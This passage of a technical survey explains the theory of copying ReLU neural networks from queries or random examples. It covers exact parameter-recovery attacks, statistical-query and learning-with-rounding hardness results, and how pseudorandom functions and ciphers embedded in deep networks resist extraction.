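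Sometimes the changes in slope within a cluster cancel, so the difference between the two sides is close to zero and gives no usable direction. The bump is an example, since 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Chen and colleagues prove that the whole cluster is then close to a linear function, which the regression already includes. If the grid is coarser than the bump, the copy omits the bump.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is far from practical. For 10 units, 100 inputs, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 and a 10 percent chance of failure, the formula for the interval length gives roughly 10^−16, and a further factor makes the interval even shorter. The attacker would have to measure more than 10^16 gradients. The copy may also contain many more units than the target, so it doesn't reveal the target's width. Daniely and Granot's algorithm reveals the width because it finds exactly one boundary for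 each unit.

### No fixed list of inputs is enough

An attacker might prefer to prepare one list of inputs and send it to every target. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, September 2026) proved that no finite list can identify all ReLU networks. For any finite set of inputs between 0 and 1, there are two different networks, each with three hidden units, that give the same replies on the whole set. The proof picks a gap between neighbouring inputs and gives each network a different bump inside it, so both networks output zero on every input in the list.

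An attacker who adapts queries to earlier replies still faces this problem, because if every reply is zero, the queries leave gaps where a bump can fit. Daniely and Granot's exact recovery relies on excluding such networks as well as on adaptive queries.

The result depends on the ReLU's sharp bend. The sigmoid and tanh functions, common in older networks, are analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point. An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, so it can't form an isolated bump. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for a network with q parameters built from analytic functions, the replies to almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine the function exactly, but the theorem doesn't give an efficient way to compute the network from those replies.

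Random inputs also provide enough information to copy a ReLU network approximately. Sarangi and colleagues show that if the inputs and weights are bounded, a number of random examples proportional to q·ln q ensures that any network of the same shape that fits them is close to the target on average. The remaining obstacle is the computing time needed to find such a network.

### What random examples can do

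For Gaussian inputs, the evidence that this computation is hard mostly concerns restricted methods. A correlational statistical query method repeatedly chooses a function h and receives the average of f(x)·h(x) over all inputs, with a small error, instead of seeing individual examples. Training a network by gradient descent on the squared error works in essentially this way. Two groups proved in 2020 that no such method can learn all networks with one hidden layer in polynomial time when the output weights have mixed signs, as Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*.

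Mixed signs are a problem because they let correlations cancel. Consider

f(x) = |x1| + |x2| − |x1 + x2|/√2 − |x1 − x2|/√2

Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLU units, |t| = r(t) + r(−t), so this network has eight units. Under Gaussian inputs, it has zero correlation with every polynomial of degree three or less. If the two relevant directions are hidden among 1,000 dimensions, a method that looks for correlations has to test polynomials of degree four, which include about 40 billion products of four coordinates. Using more directions with alternating signs raises the degree of the first nonzero correlation to about k/2 for k units.

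Queries avoid this difficulty. A random line crosses the example's four boundaries at four separate points, and the change in gradient at each point gives one of the hidden directions. For a network with 1,000 inputs, this takes about 8,000 queries, plus those used to search for the crossing points.

Cryptographic proofs rule out all efficient algorithms, not just those that use correlations, but they need other conditions. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for Gaussian inputs when the replies contain a small amount of Gaussian noise. For exact replies, a corollary in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) covers inputs that are uniformly random bits. It assumes that it is hard to solve learning with rounding (LWR), the problem of finding a hidden vector from rounded inner products modulo a whole number.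 Neither result rules out an efficient algorithm that learns from exact replies on random Gaussian inputs, the setting closest to Chen and colleagues' theorem.

### The October 2026 result

If all the output weights are positive, correlations can't cancel in this way. Even so, the best earlier algorithms for learning such sums from random Gaussian examples had running times that grew faster than any polynomial in the number of units or in 1/ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε for units without biases. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (2026) claims essentially the same result. Both papers appeared in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the proofs.

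The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues has four stages:

1. Remove the linear part. Since r(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, the network is a linear function plus a sum of absolute values. The average of f(x)·x gives the linear function. What remains is the same whichever side of its boundary each unit is active on, so the sign ambiguity does no harm here either.
2. Find rough directions. From high-order correlations, the learner estimates a matrix that adds up w·wᵀ over all units, each multiplied by a high power of |w·z|, where z is a random vector. If z happens to align twice as well with one unit's w as with any other, the 20th power turns this into a factor of about a million. The matrix's leading eigenvector then points almost along that w. The learner tries many vectors z to cover all the units that matter.
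3. Improve the directions. For each candidate, the learner keeps a selected subset of the examples, in which the part of w that the candidate misses becomes the dominant direction. Applying stage 2 to this subset shows which way to rotate the candidate. The learner then discards candidates that are not close to any unit, merges near-duplicates so that at most k remain, and repeats. Each round reduces the angles by a constant factor.
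4. Fit the output weights by linear regression.

Stage 2 could originally have taken more than polynomial time. A random vector z in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every w, so its inner product with each w is small, and a high power of that inner product is too small to estimate. Diakonikolas and colleagues solve this problem by using vectors z with complex entries, which keep the estimation error much smaller.

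Queries are therefore no longer needed to copy positive sums of ReLUs without biases in polynomial time, if the copy only has to be accurate on Gaussian inputs. When the weights are in general position, queries still allow an exact copy, which is correct for any input distribution.

Queries keep their larger advantage over random examples for networks with mixed signs, which ordinary training produces. Among the algorithms for random examples that Diakonikolas and colleagues list, the fastest takes time (dk/ε)^O(k), for units without biases. With 100 inputs, 10 units and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^40 steps even if the constant in the exponent is 1. With queries, the time is polynomial, even if the units have biases. The new algorithm can't simply be extended to mixed signs, because it uses only correlations and is therefore subject to the 2020 lower bounds. A different kind of algorithm might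 succeed if the replies are exact, but whether one exists is open even for units without biases.

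## ReLU networks with two hidden layers

In a network with two hidden layers, the units of the second layer read the outputs of the first layer instead of the input. If the first layer has k1 units and the second has k2, the network computes

h_i = r(w_i·x + b_i), for i = 1 to k1

f(x) = u_1·r(v_1·h + c_1) + … + u_k2·r(v_k2·h + c_k2)

where h is the list of first-layer outputs. An attacker with queries can recover most of these networks exactly in polynomial time, provided that the first layer is no wider than the input and the second is several times wider than the first. From random Gaussian examples, no polynomial-time algorithm can copy every network with two hidden layers if learning with rounding (LWR) is hard. Nobody seems to know whether queries are enough to copy all of them.

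### Straight boundaries and bent ones

The extra layer creates a new difficulty. At a critical point some unit switches on or off, but the change in slope doesn't show which layer that unit belongs to. Take this network with two inputs:

h1 = r(x1), h2 = r(x2)

f(x) = r(h1 + h2 − 1) + r(h1 + h2 + 1)

The first-layer units switch between active and inactive at the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. The first unit of the second layer switches where h1 + h2 = 1. Where x1 and x2 are both positive, this boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 1. Where x2 is negative, h2 is 0 and the boundary is x1 = 1, so it bends at (1, 0). It bends at (0, 1) for the same reason. In general, a second-layer boundary is flat until it meets a first-layer boundary, where it bends. The last unit never switches, because h1 + h2 + 1 is always positive.

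Daniely and Granot use the bends to tell the layers apart. (They call these networks three-layer because they count the output as a layer.) Their attack has four steps:

1. Find all critical points along one line by binary search, as for a single hidden layer. Subtracting the gradients on the two sides of each point gives the hyperplane that contains the boundary there.
2. Discard the second-layer hyperplanes. For each hyperplane on the list, move within it to the far side of every other hyperplane in turn, and test whether the slope still changes there. On a first-layer hyperplane it always does. On a second-layer one, the test fails once the move has crossed a first-layer boundary, because the real boundary has bent away.
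3. Find the active side of each first-layer unit. From a point on its boundary, take a small step perpendicular to the weight vectors of all the other first-layer units, so that only this unit's output can change. The network's output changes only if the step leads to the active side.
4. Remove the first layer. For any list y of non-negative numbers, solve w_i·x + b_i = y_i for all i and query the solution x. A ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, so the second layer receives exactly y. The attacker can now query the second layer on its own, and it is a network with one hidden layer.

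In the example, the first-layer boundaries are the axes themselves, so the attacker searches along a slanted line, x2 = x1 + 0.5:

| Critical point | Gradient before | Gradient after | Candidate boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | x2 = 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | x1 = 0 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | x1 + x2 = 1 |

The point (2, −1) lies on the line x1 + x2 = 1 but beyond x2 = 0. The network is linear around this point, with gradient (2, 0), so the attacker rejects x1 + x2 = 1 as a first-layer candidate. On x1 = 0, the slope also changes at (0, −1) and (0, 2), so that line belongs to the first layer. Moving right from (0, 0.5) changes the output and moving left doesn't, so the unit is active where x1 > 0.

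With one hidden layer, the attacker could guess the active sides and repair the errors with a linear correction at the end. That doesn't work for the first of two hidden layers, because the attacker must know the second layer's inputs.

The remaining problem differs slightly from the previous section's because first-layer outputs are never negative. A second-layer boundary might cross a given axis only at a negative value, where the attacker can't query, so the attacker searches the positive half of every axis. If a unit switches anywhere among the non-negative inputs, its sum v·y + c has one sign at the origin and the other somewhere else, so increasing at least one coordinate from zero must eventually switch it. In the example, the attacker finds the unit r(y1 + y2 − 1) on both axes and merges the duplicates. The unit that never switches contributes the remaining linear function, y1 + y2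 + 1.

The number of queries is polynomial but much larger than for one hidden layer. First-layer boundaries divide a line into at most k1 + 1 segments, and each second-layer unit can switch at most once in each segment. With 784 inputs, 50 first-layer units and 200 second-layer units, there are at most 50 + 200 · 51 = 10,250 critical points. Measuring the gradients takes up to 16 million queries, and testing all pairs of hyperplanes, at three queries per test, takes up to 315 million. Together these would cost up to about $33,000 at Amazon's 2016 price, compared with $17 for the digit network in the previous section. The actual cost would be lower because most second-layer hyperplanes would fail an early test and need no further ones.

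### Which networks qualify

Daniely and Granot's theorem rests on three assumptions, including general position. Besides the conditions in the previous section, general position now requires every flat piece of a second-layer boundary to lie in its own hyperplane, so that the boundary leaves the hyperplane when it bends. As before, almost all weights satisfy this, but pruned networks may not. If pruning leaves a second-layer unit with a single input, as in r(h1 − 1), its boundary is the line x1 = 1, which never bends and so passes every test in step 2.

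The first layer's weight vectors must also be linearly independent, which requires the layer to be no wider than the input (k1 ≤ d). Without independence, the perpendicular direction in step 3 may not exist and the equations in step 4 may have no solution. Random weights are independent with probability 1 if k1 ≤ d. A classifier of 784-pixel images with 500 first-layer units can meet this condition, but a credit model with 20 inputs and 100 first-layer units can't.

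Finally, the second layer's output must respond to a change in any single first-layer output, whatever the values of the others. If we drop the last unit from the example, the network is r(h1 + h2 − 1), which is 0 everywhere near (0, 0.5), so the output doesn't show that the first-layer unit h1 switches there.

For random weights, this fails only if some non-negative input turns off all the second-layer units at once. Their boundaries divide the k1-dimensional space of first-layer outputs into at most (e·k2/k1)^(k1+1) regions, each with its own pattern of active units, out of 2^k2 conceivable patterns. If a weight is as likely to be positive as negative, no pattern is more likely to occur than any other, so the all-off pattern occurs with probability at most

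(e·k2/k1)^(k1+1) / 2^k2

For k1 = 50 and k2 = 200, the bound is about one in 20 million. For k2 = 100 it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Daniely and Granot conclude that k2 ≥ 3.5·k1 is enough for large networks. Many classifiers have the opposite shape, with each layer narrower than the last. Training may also make the weights less random than the calculation assumes.

This last assumption excludes the network of Jagielski and colleagues that is nonzero only in one small box of inputs. Its second layer is a single unit that is off almost everywhere. A small random change to the weights doesn't make the network satisfy the assumption, because a unit that is off by a clear margin stays off. The other two assumptions mostly rule out coincidences, at least when the first layer is narrow, but this one rules out a range of networks that an owner could build on purpose.

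Daniely and Granot acknowledge that two hidden layers are too few for most practical networks.

### Rounded sums and random examples

LWR starts from a secret list w of n whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. For any input x of the same form, the LWR function computes w·x, takes the remainder modulo q, and rounds it to one of p evenly spaced levels:

f_w(x) = (1/p) · round((p/q) · (w·x mod q))

With q = 100 and p = 10, a remainder of 37 gives 0.4. A result of 1 counts as 0, because the levels wrap around. The task is to distinguish random examples of f_w from examples with random labels. Gaussian elimination would reveal w if there were no rounding, but the rounding errors add up during elimination, much as flipped labels do in LPN.

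The reply of an LWR function depends only on w·x, which is a whole number of at most about q²n. A zigzag function of w·x with a limited number of pieces can therefore compute the reply, and a ReLU network needs only one hidden layer to represent such a function. The next section describes a construction that converts this network on whole numbers into a network on real, Gaussian inputs. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) improved the construction so that it adds only one hidden layer. An efficient learner for networks with two hidden layers would therefore solve LWR, because anyone can convert LWR examples into Gaussian examples of the larger network without knowing w.

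The theorem rules out only learners that achieve an error that shrinks as a power of 1/d. It also assumes that LWR is hard for algorithms that take slightly more than polynomial time. Researchers consider this plausible, since the best attacks on the underlying lattice problems are much slower. But they have deduced the hardness of LWR from that of the better-studied LWE only when q is large compared with the number of examples. Here q is polynomial in n and the learner may ask for any polynomial number of examples, so the assumption is a separate conjecture. Several proposed encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers also rely on it.

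The theorem also concerns networks whose size grows with the number of inputs, d. Chen, Klivans and Meka showed in 2020 that Gaussian examples are enough to learn ReLU networks of any depth in time polynomial in d if the networks have a fixed number of units and no biases.

### Learners that see only averages

The same 2022 paper proves a second lower bound that needs no unproved assumption but applies only to statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and receives a number within τ of the average of φ over all inputs x and their outputs y. The correlational queries in the previous section are the special case in which φ is proportional to y. A learner with polynomially many examples can answer statistical queries itself if τ isn't too small, and most known methods with proofs for neural networks need only such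 queries.

Parities show why averages can be useless. If a parity's output y is written as +1 or −1, any φ(x, y) equals a(x) + b(x)·y for some functions a and b, with |b| ≤ 1. If the target is the parity χ_S, the average of φ is the average of a plus the Fourier coefficient of b at S. The squares of these coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of them have absolute value τ or larger. For every other set S, the average of a is an acceptable reply, and it does not depend on S. With 100 bits and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of the 2^100 parities, so the learner needs about 10^24 queries.

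A parity depends only on the sum of the relevant bits, so it too is a zigzag function of a sum and needs only one hidden layer. After converting to Gaussian inputs, the paper concludes that no statistical-query algorithm can learn all networks with two hidden layers from polynomially many queries, unless its tolerance is smaller than any fixed power of 1/d.

Vempala and Wilmes showed in 2019 that no such bound is possible for a class in which any two functions disagree on almost every input. This result does not apply to the converted networks, because any two of them agree on a substantial share of inputs.

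A statistical-query bound alone is weak evidence that a class is hard. The paper points out that a learner with access to individual examples could select those on which a converted network reveals its parity, then find the hidden subset by Gaussian elimination. The paper therefore gives another proof using learning-with-rounding (LWR) functions, on which both statistical-query algorithms and Gaussian elimination fail.

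### Chosen inputs reveal the LWR secret

Neither lower bound applies to an attacker who can choose inputs, and such an attacker can easily steal the LWR networks. This attack follows from the formulas in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, though the paper doesn't describe it.

Suppose first that the attacker can query f_w directly, with q = 100 and p = 10, and that the first secret number is 37. The input with a 1 in the first position and 0s elsewhere gives a remainder of 37 and the reply 0.4, so the secret number is between 35 and 44. With a 10 in the first position instead, w·x is 370, the remainder is 70 and the reply is 0.7, so the number ends in 7 and must be 37. Each number takes two queries, so a secret of 500 numbers takes 1,000.

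For other values of q and p, the attacker can put 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in the position. The first reply narrows the secret number to a range of length q/p, and each doubling halves the range. A reply to a doubled input is consistent with several separate ranges, but if p is at least 3, the previous range overlaps only one of them. The attack therefore needs about 1 + log2(q/p) queries per position.

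The converted network accepts real numbers and sorts each into one of q bins, numbered 0 to q − 1. A ReLU network can't jump from one bin number to the next, so there is a narrow zone around each bin edge where the conversion is unreliable. The network also computes a function s of each coordinate that is 0 outside these zones, 1 in their middle, and slopes in between. One would expect to read f_w from inputs well inside their bins, but there the network outputs 0, a side effect of the trick that saves a hidden layer. It reveals f_w when one coordinate lies low on a slope, with s between 0 and 1/d, and all the others are well inside their bins. The output is then

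s · f_w(bin numbers)

The function s doesn't depend on the secret, so the attacker knows it. To learn the first secret number, the attacker puts the last coordinate on the slope at the edge of bin 0, the first coordinate in the middle of bin 1, then bin 2, then bin 4 and so on, and all the others in the middle of bin 0. Dividing each reply by s gives the value of f_w that the attack above needs. To learn the last secret number, the attacker puts a different coordinate on the slope. Once the attacker knows w, the public construction gives an exact copy of the network.

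The slopes are extremely narrow. With 100 inputs and the construction's size parameter set to 2, the zones cover about 10^−40 of the Gaussian distribution, so the attacker must specify one coordinate to more than 40 decimal places. This is efficient in theory because the number of digits grows slowly with d. The owner couldn't run the network accurately on an ordinary computer either.

This attack works because the attacker knows which family the network comes from. Daniely and Granot's algorithm wouldn't recover these networks, because the networks have many first-layer units for each input, and those units have parallel weight vectors.

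### Arbitrary networks under queries

The small-box network shows that queries cannot exactly recover every network with two hidden layers. It does not settle whether queries can always produce a copy that is accurate on Gaussian inputs, as Chen and colleagues' 2021 algorithm does for one hidden layer. The 2022 hardness paper listed the gap between that algorithm and the deeper networks that are hard to copy through queries as an open problem, and for two hidden layers it appears to remain open.

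Later work gives up either speed or generality. *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023) gives an algorithm for deep ReLU networks that makes polynomially many queries, but its running time is exponential in measures of the network's size and in 1/ε. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports a polynomial-time attack and demonstrates it on a network with eight hidden layers, but success on trained networks doesn't prove that arbitrary ones can be extracted in polynomial time.

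*Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) proved that queries can recover all the parameters of certain deep networks, to any accuracy, in polynomial time for a fixed depth. The units in these networks output t^k, for an even k of at least 4, instead of max(0, t). The networks have no biases, their layers don't widen towards the output, and all weights above the first layer are non-negative. These conditions make the output a convex function of the input, so the inputs with output at most 1 form a convex region, which the attacker can sample from with a random walk.

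Because k is even, flipping the sign of any w_i·x doesn't change the output, so the values w_i·x are uncorrelated across the region. The attacker computes one matrix from the sampled points and another from the gradients at those points. The attacker can then recover the weight vectors from the two matrices, as long as the units are different enough.

Tang and colleagues then remove the first layer and repeat, as Daniely and Granot do. To give the next layer negative inputs, which even powers of real numbers can't produce, they use complex inputs and compute the network's value at each one from several real queries. With quartic units (k = 4) and four hidden layers, the output is a polynomial of degree 256, and fitting it directly would take on the order of d^256 queries. The exponent in their bound grows roughly as the square of the depth.

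The method doesn't carry over to ReLU networks. Polynomials are analytic, so they can't form the isolated bumps that ReLU networks can. The non-negative weights also prevent units from cancelling one another.

A proof that networks with two hidden layers can't be stolen through queries can't use LWR functions in this form, because a few well-chosen inputs reveal the functions' secret. The known hardness proof against queries uses pseudorandom functions, but the simplest ones that cryptographers have built from widely accepted assumptions need more than two hidden layers.

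## Deep networks that hide a pseudorandom function

A pseudorandom function (PRF) has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone who doesn't have the key. If a ReLU network is built around a PRF in the right way, no efficient attacker can copy it through queries, even approximately and even with arbitrary real-valued inputs. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and applies only to networks built around a random key. The shallowest such networks whose security has been proved from a widely accepted assumption have six hidden layers.

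### The distinguishing game

A PRF family contains one function f_s from d-bit strings to single bits for every key s, and anyone with the key can compute f_s quickly. A game defines what it means for the outputs to look random:

1. A referee flips a coin. If it lands heads, the referee picks a random key s and will answer queries with f_s. If it lands tails, the referee will answer with a truly random function, whose value on each input is an independent coin flip.
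2. The player queries as many inputs as time allows, and may choose each one in the light of earlier replies.
3. The player guesses how the coin landed.

A blind guess wins half the time. The family is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time player beats that rate by more than a negligible amount, one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/d. A random function on 128-bit inputs has 2^128 values, too many for the referee to store, but the referee can flip the coins as queries arrive and record the results so that a repeated query gets the same reply.

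The security of a PRF depends entirely on the player's limited computing time. A player with unlimited time would win by trying every key. If keys have 128 bits, the family has at most 2^128 members, so by the counting formula in the first section, about 9,300 random examples determine a copy with 1 percent error at 99 percent confidence.

### A learner would win the game

The argument behind Valiant's 1984 remark about ciphers shows that no efficient learner can copy a PRF, even with queries. Suppose that a learner queries f_s and then outputs a hypothesis h that is right on 51 percent of random inputs, averaged over keys. A player can use this learner to win the game:

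1. Run the learner, pass its queries to the referee and return the replies.
2. When the learner outputs h, pick a random input x and query it.
3. If h(x) matches the reply, guess that the referee is using the PRF. Otherwise, guess the random function.

If the referee is using the PRF, this guess is right 51 percent of the time. If the referee is using a random function, the reply at x is a coin flip independent of h, so h(x) matches it half the time, unless the learner happened to query x. With 128-bit inputs and a trillion queries, the chance of that is about 3 in 10^27. The player therefore wins 50.5 percent of games. This half-percent advantage over random guessing is far from negligible, so if the family is pseudorandom, no such learner exists.

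The argument holds whatever form h takes, so it also rules out improper learning. It applies even to uniformly random inputs, where the harmonic sieve succeeds against DNF formulas. An efficient thief can do essentially no better than store the replies to its queries and guess on all other inputs.

### From long chains to shallow circuits

*Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen, 2017) begins with a challenge from Alan Turing. He had written a small program on a Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for an untried number. In 1984, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali turned this idea into the definition above and showed how to build a PRF from any pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its input.

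The generator G turns a short random string into one twice as long that no efficient test can distinguish from a random string. To compute f_s(101), we apply G to the key s and keep the right half of the result because the first bit is 1. We then apply G to that half and keep the left half of the result because the second bit is 0. Finally, we apply G once more and keep the right half because the third bit is 1. The output is one bit of the final string.

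The security proof replaces the two halves of G(s) with independent random strings, then does the same one level down, and continues until every output is random. A player who can tell the first version from the last must notice one of the d replacements, and so can tell outputs of G from random strings. Later work showed that such a generator can be built from any one-way function, so if one-way functions exist, polynomial-size circuits are hard to copy even with queries.

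These circuits are deep, however, because each application of G needs the output of the previous one. Kearns and Valiant found hard functions that shallow circuits can compute. Decryption in their argument raises a ciphertext to a secret power, which normally takes a long chain of squarings. But the eavesdropper can compute all the squares herself and add them to each example. The circuit then only has to multiply the squares that the secret exponent selects. Constant depth is enough if the circuit has threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. Kearns and Valiant could therefore prove that constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, but only from random examples that include these squares.

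Kharitonov removed both limits in 1993. According to *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021), his result even covers constant-depth circuits without threshold gates on uniform inputs, under a relatively strong assumption about factoring. Such circuits can't offer full protection, because Linial, Mansour and Nisan showed in the same year that they can be learned from uniform random examples in quasi-polynomial time. No comparable algorithm is known for constant-depth threshold circuits.

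In 1997 Naor and Reingold constructed a PRF that these threshold circuits can compute. The key is a list of secret numbers a0, a1, …, ad, and the function raises a public number g to the product of a0 and those a_i for which bit i of the input is 1. A small example uses g = 2 modulo 23 and the key (3, 4, 7, 5). The input 101 selects 4 and 5, so the exponent is 3 · 4 · 5 = 60. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so 2^60 equals 2^5 = 32 modulo 23, and the result is 9. Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, and a final step reduces the result to one bit.

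The security proof assumes that the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) problem is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm given g^a and g^b for random a and b can tell g^(ab) from a random power of g. The construction is a special case of the 1984 one. The generator at level i turns h into the pair h and h^(a_i), and under DDH this pair looks like two unrelated random powers. Because successive exponents multiply, the circuit can compute one product of selected numbers instead of evaluating d levels in sequence. Krause and Lucks showed in 2001 that four layers of threshold gates are enough for this circuit.

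A large quantum computer could solve the DDH problem. *Pseudorandom Functions and Lattices* (Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen, 2011) used learning with errors (LWE) to build the first shallow PRFs with no known quantum attack. Its main function also multiplies a selected subset of secret values, in this case matrices modulo q, and then rounds the result. Each input bit only determines whether a matrix enters the product, so the doubling attack on LWR functions from the previous section doesn't apply.

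### Threshold gates as ReLU units

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, whose results on random examples appear in the previous section, also carries these circuits over to neural networks. Take a threshold gate whose weights are whole numbers. When its inputs are bits, their weighted sum S is a whole number too, and the gate should output 1 if S is at least t. Two ReLU units do this:

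r(S − t + 1) − r(S − t)

If S is at most t − 1, both terms are zero. If S is t or more, the first term is 1 larger than the second. For instance, r(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) − r(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) outputs 1 when at least two of three bits are 1. The next layer's weights can perform the subtraction, so a circuit with L layers of gates becomes a ReLU network with L hidden layers and at most two units per gate.

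The DDH function therefore fits into four hidden layers. If a service accepted only 0s and 1s as inputs, Valiant's observation would apply directly, and no efficient attacker could predict this network's outputs.

### Inputs between the bits

But a ReLU network accepts any real numbers. The proof then fails, because an attacker may query an input such as (0.5, 0.3, 7), and the referee in the game only answers bit strings. This is more than a technical gap. Shamir, in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk on joint work with three colleagues, illustrates the danger with a network of one unit:

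r(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1)

The network outputs 1 for the bit string 101 and 0 for every other bit string, so it is one of Angluin's single-string functions. An attacker who can query only bit strings can't find the secret string efficiently, but with real inputs, n queries are enough for an n-bit string. Here n = 3, so the attacker starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and adds 3 to one coordinate at a time. The network outputs 2.5, 0 and 2.5, and a positive output means that the secret string has a 1 in that position. For a 100-bit string, real inputs reduce the number of queries from about 10^30 to 100.

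Real ciphers have the same weakness when they are written as networks. A block cipher is a keyed function that scrambles blocks of bits, and the most widely used one, AES, has withstood more than two decades of attempts to break it. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Shamir's talk, studies the natural way to write such a cipher as a ReLU network, which replaces each small operation on bits with a few units that agree with it on 0s and 1s. An attacker who can also submit other numbers can recover secret key material in a number of steps that grows only linearly. In experiments on the complete AES-128 cipher, the attack succeeded every time. It does not weaken the cipher itself, because it depends on inputs that the network accepts but the cipher does not.

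### The Daniely–Vardi lift

Daniely and Vardi had already devised a conversion that avoids this problem. It turns a function f of bits into a ReLU network on real numbers that reveals nothing beyond f. They used it for a different purpose, to prove that networks with three hidden layers are hard to learn from random Gaussian examples.

The obvious approach is to convert each real input z_j into a bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and then compute f. Write sign(z) for the resulting bit string. A ReLU network can't compute sign exactly because it jumps at zero and the network's output is continuous. The lift therefore uses two continuous functions of each input, which depend on a small number δ:

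- The soft sign is 0 below −δ and 1 above δ, and rises in a straight line in between.
- The warning function is 1 between −δ and δ and 0 beyond ±2δ, with straight slopes in between.

Let bad(z) be the sum of the warnings over all inputs. The lifted network computes

r(f(soft sign of z) − bad(z))

The following table shows what happens with δ = 0.1 and three inputs.

| Input z | Soft signs | bad(z) | Output |
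|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, −0.7, 0.8) | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | f(101) |
| (1.2, −0.7, 0.15) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | r(f(101) − 0.5) |
| (1.2, −0.7, 0.05) | (1, 0, 0.75) | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the inner network receives 0.75 in place of a bit, and its output there might reveal something about the key. But that output is at most 1, because the pair of ReLU units that forms the last threshold gate always gives a value between 0 and 1, whatever it receives. Subtracting a warning of 1 therefore brings the total to zero or below, and the outer ReLU returns 0. Whenever the warnings stay below 1, every soft sign is an exact bit. So for every real input z, without exception, the output is

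r(f(sign z) − bad(z))

Because the function *bad* doesn't depend on the key, anyone who can query f on bits can compute the lifted network's output on any real input with one such query. Real-valued queries therefore reveal no more than bit queries do.

The conversion adds only two hidden layers, so a network with L hidden layers on bits becomes one with L + 2 on real numbers. In the first added layer, four units per input, which switch at −2δ, −δ, δ and 2δ, are enough to form both the soft sign and the warning. The later layers pass bad(z) along unchanged because it is never negative, and the outer ReLU takes the second added layer.

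δ also does not have to be extremely small. With 128 standard Gaussian inputs and δ = 0.00005, the warning is zero on about 99 percent of inputs, and the two functions have slopes of 10,000 and 20,000.

If attackers could see only random examples, a steep enough soft sign would suffice without a warning function, because hardly any random inputs would land on the slope. An attacker with queries can choose inputs that do, which is why the subtraction matters.

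### The theorem

The 2022 paper states the result as follows. Suppose that ReLU networks with L hidden layers can compute a PRF on bits. Then no efficient attacker with queries can copy every network with L + 2 hidden layers to an average squared error of 1/16 or less on Gaussian inputs. To prove it, suppose that such an attacker exists and use it to predict the PRF:

1. Whenever the attacker queries a real input z, query the PRF at sign(z), subtract bad(z), apply the ReLU and return the result.
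2. When the attacker outputs a copy h, pick a fresh random bit string x. Draw d Gaussian numbers and make the j-th one positive if x_j is 1 and negative if it is 0. The resulting z follows the Gaussian distribution exactly.
3. Predict that f(x) is 1 if h(z) is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

On about 99 percent of inputs, the warning is zero and the lifted network outputs f(x). If the prediction is wrong on one of these inputs, h is off by at least 1/2, so the squared error there is at least 1/4. Since the average squared error is at most 1/16, this can happen on at most a quarter of inputs. The predictions are therefore right at least 74 percent of the time, which contradicts Valiant's observation.

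For comparison, a copy that always outputs 1/2 has an average squared error of just under 1/4 without making any queries. A slightly more careful version of the argument, which measures the squared error on fresh inputs directly, shows that no efficient attacker can achieve an error clearly below 1/4.

The searches in the previous two sections can find plenty of critical points here, but they fail because the attacker could have calculated the slopes around those points in advance. The signs of the inputs divide the input space into 2^d regions. If f is 0 on a region's bit string, the lifted network outputs 0 throughout the region. If f is 1, the output there is r(1 − bad(z)), the same formula for every key. The attacker can therefore learn only one bit from each region, the value of f, and one query near the middle is enough to reveal it.

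Applied to the four-layer DDH function, the theorem shows that networks with six hidden layers are hard to copy. Lattice-based PRFs give the same result under LWE for some constant number of hidden layers that the paper doesn't calculate. The paper describes this as the first known proof that learning from queries over continuous inputs can fail for computational reasons.

### Protecting a cipher inside a network

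Gerault and colleagues had a more practical goal, which was to keep a cipher secure inside a network that might use it to decrypt inputs or check that a user is authorised. Their solution has the same structure as the lift. It first pushes each input towards 0 or 1, with a slope between one third and two thirds. It then subtracts a mask that is at least 1 wherever some input is on the slope, which forces the output to zero there. Inputs of exactly 0 or 1 are unaffected, so the network still computes the cipher correctly.

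The proof also follows the lift. On all other inputs, an attacker who knows the cipher's output for the corresponding bit string can compute the network's output without the key. The protection adds a constant number of layers and a number of units proportional to the number of inputs and outputs, a small addition to a network that already contains a cipher.

The mask also works for signatures. Without it, a network that checks signatures might accept some list of real numbers that corresponds to no valid signature. With the mask, the network rejects everything on the slopes, so anyone who finds a real-valued signature that passes can convert it into an ordinary forgery. Angluin and Kharitonov's signature argument would need a safeguard of this kind to apply to a network with real inputs.

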